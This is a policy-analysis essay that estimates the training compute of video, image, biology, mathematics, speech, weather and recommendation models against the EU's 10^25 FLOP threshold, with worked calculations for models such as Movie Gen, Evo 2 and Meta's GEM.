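Video generators work on compressed video. Movie Gen's compressor shrinks a clip eightfold in height, width and time, and the main model treats each 2 × 2 block of the result as one token. A clip of 256 frames at 768 × 768 pixels becomes 48 × 48 × 32 = 73,728 tokens. In training, the model receives a mixture of the compressed clip and random noise, and learns how to change the mixture to recover the clip.

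The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, works badly for sequences this long because it leaves out attention (relating each token to the others), whose cost grows with the square of the number of tokens. Nvidia (2025), in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, warns that the formula is inaccurate for its own video models for this reason, and lists the cost of each operation. Attention takes about 4 × L² × d operations per layer in the forward pass, where L is the number of tokens in the clip and d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token). The backward pass costs about twice as much again, so for each clip:

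attention compute ≈ 12 × L² × d × layers

Movie Gen has 30 billion parameters, 48 layers and a width of 6,144. Meta trained it first on small images, then on small videos, then on larger videos. The table gives the compute for each stage under both formulas, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Training stage | Samples | Tokens per sample | 6 × parameters × tokens | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
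| Images, 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.09 | under 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Video, 256 pixels | 395 million | 8,192 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Video, 768 pixels | 73.8 million | 73,728 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 2.40 |
| All stages | | | 1.65 | 1.51 | 3.2 |

The total is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the 10^25 threshold. Attention accounts for nearly half of it, whereas for Llama 3.1 405B the detailed count was only about 6% higher than the simple formula's estimate.

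This estimate treats every clip as 256 frames long, which overstates the compute because Meta also trained on clips of 128 and 192 frames. But it leaves out fine-tuning, the images that Meta mixed in with the videos, and two smaller models that work alongside the main one. One is a 7-billion-parameter model that sharpens the picture, and the other is a 13-billion-parameter model that adds sound. None of these omissions looks big enough to triple the total.

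Epoch AI doesn't show how it arrived at "slightly under" 10^25, so it is hard to say where the difference comes from. The difference matters because a rival that used a little more compute than Movie Gen would exceed the threshold if Movie Gen took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but would have needed about three times as much if Movie Gen took 3.2 × 10^24. No preference test can show that a rival used three times the compute.

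### Better videos from the same compute

Epoch AI is right that video quality improves with more training compute. When the Movie Gen team compared versions of its model from the last stage of training, raters preferred the one after 15,600 steps to the one after 10,200 by 16 points (wins minus losses). The team also found that the best model size for a given amount of compute closely followed the pattern Meta had found for its Llama 3 language models.

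But other changes had effects just as large. In tests on a smaller version of Movie Gen, with everything else held constant, a different training objective gained 17 points on overall quality, and a design borrowed from Llama 3 gained 19 points over the usual design for video models. Fine-tuning the main model on a small set of hand-picked videos gained 35 points and used 512 chips, compared with up to 6,144 for the main training. Each of these gains is at least twice the gap between Movie Gen and Sora. A developer with better data, training methods or model design could therefore beat Movie Gen with the same compute or less.

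ByteDance seems to have done roughly this. ByteDance Seed (2025), in *Seaweed-7B*, describes a video model with 7 billion parameters that the company trained for 665,000 H100-hours at 38% utilisation:

665,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.38 ≈ 9 × 10^23 FLOP

Seaweed-7B's estimated training compute is under a tenth of the threshold and less than a third of the estimate for Movie Gen. Even at 100% utilisation, its GPU hours would yield only 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Yet it ranked second to Kling 1.6, and ahead of both Sora and Veo 2, when more than 500 raters compared videos generated from a starting image. It ranked second to Veo 2 when the models worked from text alone. ByteDance reported these results itself, so they deserve some scepticism, but Seaweed-7B remains a problem for the method unless they are badly wrong.

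The paper also explains how ByteDance saved compute. The company did all of its video compression before the main model received the data, and found that the model learned faster with the same compute than when the model did part of the compression itself. It also ran only an eighth of its training steps at the highest resolution, whereas Movie Gen's last, high-resolution stage took about three quarters of its compute. ByteDance filtered its clips until the share of unusable ones fell from 42% to 2.9%. After the main training, it fine-tuned the model on 700,000 attractive videos, then had people choose the best and worst of four outputs and trained the model on their choices.

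A company with enormous data centres might still prefer a small video model. ByteDance points out that generating a video often costs orders of magnitude more than generating text or an image, and that this favours small and medium-sized models. OpenAI and Google face the same costs and have many more users than a research project does.

However, Sora may well have needed more compute than Meta's Movie Gen to reach roughly the same quality. OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024, eight months before Meta's paper, when methods were less efficient.

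Rapidata, a company that collects human ratings, scores Veo 3 at 1,451 for quality, far ahead of Sora (1,029), Pika 2.2 from the start-up Pika (1,012) and Veo 2 (985). But Veo 3 is newer than Sora and Veo 2, so estimating its training compute calls for the same caution that kept Epoch AI from imputing a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Veo 3 seems the most likely of these three Sora and Veo models to exceed 10^25 FLOP, while Sora and Veo 2 could easily be on either side.

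### Nvidia's Cosmos models

Epoch AI reviewed Nvidia's recent releases, but its list leaves out Cosmos, a family of "world models" that generate video predicting how a scene will develop. They are mainly meant to let developers of robots and self-driving cars train and test their systems in simulation. Nvidia says it trained all the world models in its January 2025 paper on a cluster of 10,000 H100s over three months.

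If the whole cluster ran at full speed for 90 days, it would perform

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP

At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the total is 3.1 × 10^25, three times the threshold.

However, that ceiling covers everything Nvidia trained on the cluster, and the paper describes eight world models. Four are base models. Two of these, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, generate video by removing noise, as Movie Gen does. The other two, with 4 and 12 billion, predict the next piece of a video much as a language model predicts the next word. Nvidia then trained each base model further to make a derivative that takes both video and text as input. A derivative's training compute includes its base model's, but the four base models were trained separately, so the compute used to train one did not make another more capable. A threshold for individual models has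 to be applied to each one separately, or a developer could exceed it just by training many small models.

A single Cosmos model would have needed about a third of the cluster's total compute, assuming 40% utilisation, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that total among the base models by parameter count gives the largest 38%, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just over the threshold, but this assumes that no compute went to derivatives or failed runs and that the chips never sat idle. If the derivatives took as much training compute per parameter as the base models, the largest base model's share falls to 18%, or about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

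The amount of data also suggests a lower figure. Training the largest Cosmos model on one high-resolution sample (121 frames, 56,320 tokens) takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP by the formulas used for Movie Gen. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take around 850 million samples, and Nvidia had about 100 million clips for the main training. Some clips were up to a minute long and could have supplied several samples each, so the number of clips doesn't rule out 10^25 FLOP. But Meta, with a dataset of similar size, used only 74 million samples in its high-resolution stage.

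The largest Cosmos model is probably below 10^25 FLOP, but nobody outside Nvidia can be sure. It belongs with the models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out, along with Kling and Seedance.

### Kling, Seedance and the video models of 2026

Epoch AI thought that Kling and ByteDance's Seedance were probably below 10^25 FLOP, judging by their quality and their developers' hardware. The case for leaving Seedance off the list while including Veo 2 is weak, because Seedance also performs well and ByteDance has the hardware for a run of that size, as its language model Doubao-pro shows. The best reason to think that Seedance took less compute is Seaweed-7B, which suggests that ByteDance can make a competitive video model with much less.

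The published mid-2025 list has 33 models, of which 3, or 9%, are video generators. If Kling and Seedance were also above the threshold, the count would be 5 of 35, or 14%, and adding the largest Cosmos model would make it 6 of 36, or 17%. If Veo 3 were the only video generator above the threshold, the count would be 1 of 31, or 3%. These figures all assume that the 30 language models stay on the list. Whether the EU would treat a video generator as a general-purpose model, and so cover it, is a separate legal question.

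Since then every major developer has released newer video models. The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026) compared Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3, which is made by the Chinese company MiniMax. About a third of the videos had faults, such as a dancer whose appearance changed between frames, but the results were much better than in a similar test in late 2024. There is no widely cited training compute figure for any of these four models, for Seedance 2.0, or for Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates scenes that a user can move around in. A developer may have published a figure in a little-noticed technical document, but outside researchers have nothing like Movie Gen's table of training stages on which to base an estimate.

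Nvidia has continued its series with *Cosmos 3* in June 2026 and *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* in November 2026. The weights of the Cosmos 3 models are public, so anyone can count their parameters. But a compute estimate also requires the number of videos Nvidia trained the models on, which can't be determined from the weights.

Epoch AI's method would now be harder to apply. Arena (2026), a site where the public votes on pairs of AI outputs, ranked 37 video models in March 2026. Google had six of the top ten places, OpenAI had two, and Alibaba and xAI had one each. xAI's best video model was 23 points behind the leader. By the reasoning that put Sora and Veo 2 on the list, xAI's model should be on it too, since it is highly rated and the company has the chips to train it.

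However, only 40 points separated first place from tenth. On the usual Elo scale, viewers would choose the first-place model over the tenth about 56% of the time. Models that close in quality could differ several times over in compute. Movie Gen is also now more than two years old, so beating it today would take much less compute than it did in 2024. The method requires a recent, highly ranked reference model whose developer has published its compute, and all ten of these models are proprietary.

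At least one of the 2026 video models has probably used 10^25 FLOP of training compute, given what their developers now spend on chips. This is a guess based on budgets, which aren't enough to identify the specific models.

### Why no image generator was on the list

For image generators, Epoch AI used Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 as its reference. The model's paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), reports training models with up to 8 billion parameters and 5 × 10^22 FLOP, 0.5% of the threshold. Epoch AI assumed that image generators had used less compute if they performed worse than Stable Diffusion 3 and were released within a year of it. Some later generators performed very well. Recraft V3, for example, was near the top of the rankings in mid-2025, but Epoch AI judged that its developer was unlikely to have the resources for a 10^25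 FLOP run.

The same reasoning is much safer for image generators than for video generators. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a rival to Movie Gen would have needed perhaps three times its compute, while a rival to Stable Diffusion 3 would have needed 200 times. The conclusion about image generators would hold even if the comparison were off by a factor of fifty.

Another reason for the gap is that an image contains far fewer tokens than a video. Meta used about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, 3% of the total, to train Movie Gen on 1.94 billion small images. Training it on 74 million large videos took more than 25 times as much compute.

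Image generators have grown since Stable Diffusion 3, but not enough to exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives sizes of 8 billion parameters for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 12 billion for FLUX.1 and 20 billion for Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image divides a picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 1,024 × 1,024 image becomes 4,096 tokens. By the simple formula, training on each such image takes 6 × (20 × 10^9) × 4,096 ≈ 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP. To reach 10^25, Alibaba would have had to train the model on about 20 billion of them. That is ten times as many images as were used in the first stage of Movie Gen's training, and each has 16 times as many tokens. A large company could do that by training on a few billion images several times, but Epoch AI found no sign that anyone had.

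There is some doubt about whether closed products exceed 10^25 FLOP. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues thought that several commercial image and video generators might be near the compute frontier, which was then about that level. They gave OpenAI's DALL-E and Midjourney as examples of products whose developers had typically not disclosed training details.

### Image generation inside general models

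The count of zero image generators above the threshold also depends on how companies build their products. ChatGPT used to pass image requests to a separate model, DALL-E 3. In March 2025 OpenAI began using GPT-4o itself to make images, and Google introduced the same ability in its Gemini models. GPT-4o is very probably above the threshold, but it counts as a general language model because it also writes, codes and answers questions.

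Nobody can divide such a model's compute into a part for images and a part for everything else, because the model uses the same parameters for both. As companies move image generation into their main models, there are fewer separate image generators for a threshold to cover. Rahman and colleagues saw the start of this shift in 2024, when the two largest models in their data, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, already accepted images as input.

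GPT-4o has all the capabilities that made lawmakers want to cover chatbots, and it would be on the list of models above 10^25 FLOP even if it couldn't generate images. A regulator who covers it is therefore not extending the rules to an image generator unnecessarily.

Models are harder to classify when a developer takes a broad model and trains it further to do one thing. Nvidia describes its Cosmos 3 models as "omnimodal", meaning they handle many kinds of input and output. It also released versions specialised for turning text into images, turning images into video and controlling a robot. If a base model like this had used more than 10^25 FLOP, that compute would count towards its image-only derivative too. The derivative would then be a narrow model above the threshold, even though nobody had ever done a training run of that size for images. It would appear in a count of every release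 but not in a count of base models.

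## Biology, game-playing, mathematics and audio models

Epoch AI found no audio, biology or game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP. How much this should reassure critics of the threshold depends on how close the largest known models are to it. A field whose largest model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could pass the threshold within months, while one whose largest model used 10^22 FLOP would need a thousandfold increase.

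### The largest biology models

Most large biology models work much like language models, except that their tokens are amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) or the letters of DNA. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens therefore also works for estimating their training compute, though using it requires care.

ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, designs new proteins. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters, and the company gives 771 billion tokens of training data:

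6 × (98 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

But EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* puts the total at over 10^24, more than twice as much. This is probably because the 771 billion counts only unique tokens, as EvolutionaryScale specifies elsewhere. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, lists ESM3 at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. At that figure, the model processed about 1.8 trillion tokens, a little more than two passes through its data.

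Evo 2 reads and writes DNA. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, built it with Nvidia and several universities. The larger version has 40.3 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

This agrees with Brixi and colleagues' figure and is a bit less than a quarter of the threshold. The formula leaves out the extra compute needed for long sequences, which nearly doubled the estimate for Movie Gen, and Evo 2 can process a million letters at once. However, only about 1.6 trillion of its tokens came from the stages with the longest sequences. Those tokens would have to take about 21 times as much compute as the formula gives to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, which is very unlikely because the developers chose a design that limits the compute needed for long sequences.

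No biology model released since Evo 2 came out in February 2025 is widely known to have a larger published training compute figure. The closest is EDEN, a family of DNA models that Basecamp Research released in January 2026. According to *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, EDEN models have up to 28 billion parameters and were trained on up to 9.7 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the largest model trained on all of those tokens.

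Other recent models are smaller. In May 2026, Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, announced a "world model of protein biology" built on a protein model called ESMC 6B. That model's training compute was 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of ESM3's total, according to AlphaNeural's copy of its documentation, *ESMC 6B*. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, by Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, describes a specialised Google DeepMind model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. According to Epoch AI, the largest protein language models use roughly ten times as much compute as the largest specialised protein models, so a specialised model is less likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

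There could be a larger biology model that nobody has counted. Epoch AI admits that its coverage of biology is low, but argues that a published model far above the trend would have attracted attention. That seems right, though the argument doesn't apply to models that drug companies build for their own use. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* that it has limited insight into those.

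### Games, mathematics, speech and weather

Two DeepMind models that played the board game Go, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017. They used more than ten times the compute of any earlier model, but Rahman and colleagues, whose data ran to early 2024, found no later game-playing model of that scale.

For mathematics, the best-documented case is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The company's 2025 paper in *Nature* gives about 80,000 TPU-days for the main phase of training, a TPU being Google's own AI chip. If the chips were TPU v5ps, with a peak of 459 trillion operations per second, and ran at 40% utilisation, the total is

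80,000 × 86,400 seconds × 459 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Even if AlphaProof's main training phase had run at full speed on Google's next chip, which was twice as fast, it would have used only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training adds little, because the network has just 3 billion parameters. A bigger uncertainty is the compute used by the separate language model that turned about a million written problems into some 80 million formal ones for AlphaProof to practise on. The European Commission counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, so the total might have to include it. Generating the problems would have to require about seven times as much compute as the main phase to bring AlphaProof to 10^25 FLOP.

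Speech and weather models are much further below 10^25 FLOP. The third version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has 1.55 billion parameters and trained for two passes over 5 million hours of audio. It processes each 30 seconds of audio as 1,500 positions, so the simple formula gives about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers of commercial voice and music generators seldom publish such details, and one of those models may well be larger. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, which could have performed at most 2.1 × 10^22 operations in that time.

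| Model | Field | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 4.4 times |
| EDEN | DNA | about 1.6 × 10^24 | 6 times |
| AlphaProof | Mathematics | about 1.3 × 10^24 | 8 times |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 9 times |
| ESMC 6B | Proteins | 2.37 × 10^23 | 42 times |
| AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero | Go | above 10^23 | under 100 times |
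| GraphCast | Weather | at most 2.1 × 10^22 | at least 470 times |
| Whisper, third version | Speech | about 1.7 × 10^22 | 600 times |

No known speech or weather model used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and no plausible error in the estimates would change that. No DNA model has exceeded the threshold either, but one could soon.

### Why these models have stayed smaller

In biology the main limit seems to be data, and Epoch AI concludes that progress there depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated in early 2024 that the main public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. ESM3's 2.78 billion proteins supplied 771 billion tokens, or about 280 each, so 7 billion would supply roughly 1.9 trillion. Training a model the size of ESM3 on all of these tokens once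 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 would take nearly nine passes, and models usually learn less from each repetition.

DNA is more plentiful, but much of it is poor training material. Brixi and colleagues found that training on raw genomes of animals, plants and other complex organisms, which mostly don't code for protein, gave poor results on later tasks, so they chose data in and around genes instead. A model of Evo 2's size would need about 41 trillion letters to reach the threshold. According to Epoch AI, GenBank, a major public archive, grew by 31% between 2022 and 2023. If useful DNA data grew at that rate, it would take about five and a half years to increase from 9.3 trillion letters to 41 trillion. A developer could reach the threshold sooner by training a larger model, with about 180 billion parameters, on Evo 2's existing data.

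Large game-playing models are absent for lack of demand rather than lack of data. A Go program can generate training data indefinitely by playing against itself, but once it beats every human player, hardly anyone will pay for a stronger one. AlphaProof can also keep generating attempts at proofs and having the computer check them, but general models now compete with it. Google's entry in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a version of Gemini, which works in ordinary language. Mathematics, like image generation, is becoming a capability of general models, so a company that wants better proofs has less reason to train a huge separate system.

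Cost also limits the size of biology models. Epoch AI found that universities produce most of the published ones, and it estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs in the high millions of dollars. A 10^25 FLOP run would cost ten times as much, which almost no academic group could afford. Google and Meta could easily afford it, and both have worked on proteins, but neither is known to have trained a biology model at that scale. They may have decided that the improvement wouldn't justify using the chips.

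The evidence on how much extra compute improves protein models is mixed. EvolutionaryScale reports that larger versions of ESM3 solve harder design problems, such as building a protein around atoms in specified positions. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* attributes ESMC's large improvement over its predecessor, ESM2, to more data and compute. Both claims come from the models' developers, though it is plausible that more compute helps. But ESMC is also a leading protein model, and it took much less compute to train than ESM3. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* derives scaling laws that account for data quality, which is consistent with the idea that better data can partly replace more compute.

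### Years of growth remaining

Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest protein and DNA language models has grown 3.7-fold a year since about May 2021, with a range of 2.0 to 6.0. The time needed to reach the threshold is

years = ln(10^25 / current compute) / ln(yearly growth)

At the central growth rate, biology models would reach 10^25 FLOP 1.1 years after Evo 2's release, in spring 2026. The slowest rate gives 2.2 years and the fastest 0.8. Spring 2026 has passed without a known biology model above 10^25 FLOP, and the largest known biology model since Evo 2 is smaller than Evo 2.

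Extrapolating from an earlier trend would have misled forecasters even more. In early 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. The largest at the time was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model that finished training in June 2023 and used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. With eight- to tenfold annual growth, a successor would have reached 10^25 FLOP in autumn 2024. Villalobos and Atanasov later described rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 followed by a marked slowdown in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*.

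If training compute began growing 3.7-fold a year again in December 2026, starting from Evo 2's level, a biology model would pass the threshold in early 2028, or between late 2027 and early 2029 across the range. I would not put much weight on this forecast, since one large project could bring the date forward and a continued shortage of data could delay it for years. Specialised models look likely to take longer. They would need nearly five years if the largest has a tenth of Evo 2's compute and growth continues at Epoch AI's estimate of 2.2-fold a year.

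Several projects could loosen the limit on data. Basecamp Research, which sells access to what it learns from its private data collection, says the collection is more than ten times larger than all public resources combined. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (October 2026) announced $1.8 billion of commitments to produce data for training biology models. That sum includes more than $500 million that the US government had already invested, so less than $1.3 billion is new. Much of the data will describe how cells respond to interventions, which may lead to new kinds of model rather than a larger Evo 2.

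A government could supply the computing power. Argonne National Laboratory's *Predicting Evolutionary Pathways with Foundational Genome-Scale Language Models* describes a project to train a DNA model on American exascale computers, which perform at least 10^18 operations per second. A machine running continuously at exactly that speed would take 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, but a research project normally gets only a share of such a machine.

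A biology model could also exceed the threshold with little additional training if its developers started from a general model that already exceeds it. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's newer biology database, 253 of 1,196, are further-trained versions of existing models. One earlier example is Llama-molinst-protein-7b, whose developers took a small general language model from Meta and trained it to answer questions about proteins. Doing the same with Llama 3.1 405B would produce a protein model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, nearly all of it used on ordinary text. The first biology model above the threshold may appear this way, if it hasn't already.

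### Dangerous models far below the threshold

A 10^25 FLOP threshold could miss dangerous biology models, which is at least as worrying as catching harmless narrow ones. A model trained with a tiny fraction of that compute could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", in addition to its general threshold of 10^26. Developers of models above either threshold had to report on their security and safety testing. The lower threshold did not apply to chatbots or Go-playing models. In early 2024, Epoch AI knew of one biological model above 10^23 FLOP, xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of that threshold. ESM3, Evo 2, EDEN and ESMC 6B also exceed 10^23 FLOP, but all are below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

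Even a threshold of 10^23 FLOP may be too high. In August 2026, *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings* (McPhillips, 2026) reported on a study in which scientists used AI to create viral genomes unlike any known in nature. Researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford had described 16 such viruses in a 2025 preprint, using further-trained versions of Evo 1 and Evo 2. All 16 infect bacteria, not people. Evo 1 used 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighth of the 10^23 threshold and 1/800 of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

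Heim and Koessler think a separate compute threshold for biology would require compute to track risk in the field, and they doubt that it does. Evo 2 gives some reason to share their doubt. It used about 180 times as much compute as Evo 1, but its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. When Brixi and colleagues tested it on proteins from human viruses, its predictions bore no relation to how well the proteins worked, and its attempts to generate such proteins were close to random. A much smaller model trained on dangerous viruses might be far more useful to an attacker, so training data seems to matter more here than compute.

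But anyone can download Evo 2, and the same researchers warn that further training on the missing material might restore the ability. Such training would probably take little compute, so a rule based only on total FLOP would treat the original and altered versions almost identically, while a rule about training on pathogen data could distinguish them.

The better argument for 10^23 is that regulators can't examine every academic biology model, and few developers of these models check for danger themselves. According to Epoch AI, only 1.4% of biology models other than frontier language models have any documented safeguards. The order asked only for reports, so a developer whose harmless protein model was wrongly included just had to do some paperwork. The threshold seems a reasonable way to get a short list of the largest projects, but the models left off the list aren't necessarily safe.

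The word "primarily" left another gap. Meta's science model Galactica was trained with over 10^23 FLOP, partly on biological data but mostly on text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply to it. Epoch AI points out that a general model could be trained with 10^25 FLOP on some ten trillion tokens, including every known protein sequence, and its data would still be mostly text. By the token count used above, the proteins would make up about a fifth of the data. Neither of the order's thresholds would have applied to such a model, although it might contain as much biological knowledge as a specialised model that its developer had to report.

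## Recommendation, driving and robot models with undisclosed compute

Companies that build advertising or driving models have much less reason to publish their work than the academics who build most biology models, so one of their models could exceed 10^25 FLOP without appearing in any public count. Meta's advertising model has probably exceeded the threshold if a year of retraining is counted as a single total. Tesla has probably trained a driving model above the threshold, given how many chips it has, but it has published no figure. The best-documented robot models are far below the threshold.

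### How internal systems escape a search

Epoch AI's search relied on releases, leaderboards and downloads, and an internal advertising model appears in none of these. Epoch AI reviewed all of Meta's recent releases, but Meta hasn't released its advertising model, GEM. The model runs in Meta's data centres, and outsiders see only the advertisements. No public benchmark ranks such systems, because testing one properly requires the company's private records of who clicked on what. Epoch AI doesn't mention recommendation, driving or robotics among the fields it searched.

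Epoch AI's general criteria, which favour models that are record-setting, much cited or widely used, have a similar effect. A secret model gets no citations and sets no public records. The user criterion is hard to apply to GEM because billions of people see advertisements it helped to choose, but they don't use the model directly.

Robotics models are easier to learn about because start-ups publish results to attract customers and investors. But Rahman and colleagues point out that robotics developers usually have to collect their own private datasets, so outsiders don't know how much data a model was trained on, which is one of the numbers they need to estimate its compute.

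### Meta's HSTU models

A recommendation model predicts what a person will do next, such as click on an advertisement or skip a video. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a large family of these models from Meta. They treat a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats text, and process it with a new design called HSTU. The models have up to 1.5 trillion parameters, and Meta has used them on several of its services.

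Nearly all of HSTU's 1.5 trillion parameters are in embedding tables, which store a list of numbers for each user, post or product. The model looks up only a few rows for each example. The largest version had 24 layers with a width of 1,024. If each layer has five square matrices of that width, as the paper's equations roughly imply, only about 126 million parameters are used in the arithmetic for every item in the sequence. A language model with 1.5 trillion parameters would exceed 10^25 FLOP after about a trillion tokens, but using HSTU's full parameter count in the usual formula would overstate its compute by a factor of about 12,000.

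Zhai and colleagues report that a year of training for the largest model took close to the total compute of GPT-3 (roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP) or Llama 2 (roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP), two older language models. The paper's chart of ranking quality supports this, since its scale ends at a million petaFLOP of training a day, or 3.65 × 10^23 FLOP a year. Each job in the paper's main comparison of designs used 64 to 256 H100 chips, and even 256 H100s running at full speed for a year would perform 8 × 10^24 operations. The 2024 models were therefore below 10^25 FLOP, and at 8 × 10^23 FLOP a year they would have needed more than 12 years to reach it.

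The paper's results also gave Meta a strong reason to build larger models. In its tests, prediction error fell by 0.0053 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or about 0.012 for each tenfold increase in compute. According to the paper, a cut of 0.001 generally improves the company's main metrics by 0.5%. If that relationship held, a tenfold increase in compute would improve them by about 6%, which would be worth a lot of money to a company that depends on advertising.

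Recommendation models also have enough data to exceed 10^25 FLOP, unlike protein models, which are already short of new sequences. Zhai and colleagues estimate that a large recommendation system has to process a few orders of magnitude more tokens in a day than a language model like GPT-3 processed in one or two months of training.

Better designs can, however, limit training compute. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes ULTRA-HSTU, a successor to HSTU that used 60% less training compute on histories of 16,384 events and made better predictions. A company could use that saving to reduce its total compute or to train a larger model.

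### GEM, Meta's advertising model

GEM, short for Generative Ads Recommendation Model, is much larger. Meta (2025) called it the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation, "trained at the scale of large language models". This description doesn't establish whether GEM exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because GPT-3 was also a large language model and was trained with about 3% of that compute.

Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that GEM trains on "several thousand" of the latest chips at 20–25% utilisation, and that its training compute quadrupled in 12 months. This utilisation is low for a large training run, partly because user histories range from hundreds to tens of thousands of events. Meta does not say how long a training run lasts.

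PyTorch's *Generalized Dot-Product Attention* doesn't name the chip either, but it describes tests of GEM's software on Nvidia B200s limited to 750 watts. Meta reports that one piece of that software reached 1,145 trillion operations per second while keeping about 97% of the relevant circuits busy, which suggests a practical peak of about 1,180 trillion. Nvidia's nominal peak for the B200 is nearly twice that, around 2,250 trillion at 16-bit precision, and Meta doesn't say which peak its utilisation figure refers to. The table uses both peaks, with different readings of "several thousand".

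| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Peak operations per second, each | 1.18 × 10^15 | 1.18 × 10^15 | 2.25 × 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | 245 | 109 | 26 |
| FLOP in a year | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

A run of two to four months, the normal length for a leading language model, could fall above or below the threshold. In the middle case, it would total between 5.5 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A full-year run would exceed 10^25 FLOP even in the low case.

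These annual totals assume that Meta keeps all the chips working on GEM. They would be smaller if Meta uses several thousand chips only for occasional full-scale runs and far fewer for updates in between. The total for the 12 months before August 2026 would also be smaller, because compute was still growing. If it grew steadily to four times its starting rate, that year's total would be about 54% of the figure in the table, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the low case and 1.8 × 10^25 in the middle case. GEM has probably had more than 10^25 FLOP of training over a year, but it is uncertain whether any single run has exceeded that threshold.

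Meta expects to scale further. Its paper *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, for the part of GEM that processes user histories, performance keeps rising with the logarithm of compute and "shows no signs of saturation".

### One run, or everything since launch

A language model usually has a training run with a beginning and an end. A recommendation model has to keep learning, because new posts, products and advertisements appear every minute. Meta gives continuous online training as a difference between GEM and large language models. This leaves at least three ways to state a recommender's training compute:

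- the initial run, up to the point where the model goes into service
- the training done in a fixed period, such as the year that Zhai and colleagues chose
- all the training since launch that contributed to the current parameters

In the middle case above, GEM's training compute would be 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the first method (if the initial run took 60 days), 3.3 × 10^25 by the second, and 6.7 × 10^25 by the third after two years at the same rate. The first figure is below the EU threshold and the other two are well above it, although the model and chips are the same in all three.

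Counting all training compute since launch is arguably the most consistent method, because the European Commission adds fine-tuning to a language model's total, and a recommender's daily updates are also further training of the same parameters. But this total can only rise, and it is a poor guide to capability when most of the compute is used to keep the model up to date. A recommender that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP a year would exceed 10^25 just after five years, even if its recommendations were no better than in its first year. Much of its early training would have been on advertisements and videos that have since disappeared.

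A yearly figure doesn't keep rising as training continues, and it makes models of different ages comparable. But the length of the period is arbitrary. A yearly figure includes all of a language model's four-month training run but only one year of a recommender's three years of training.

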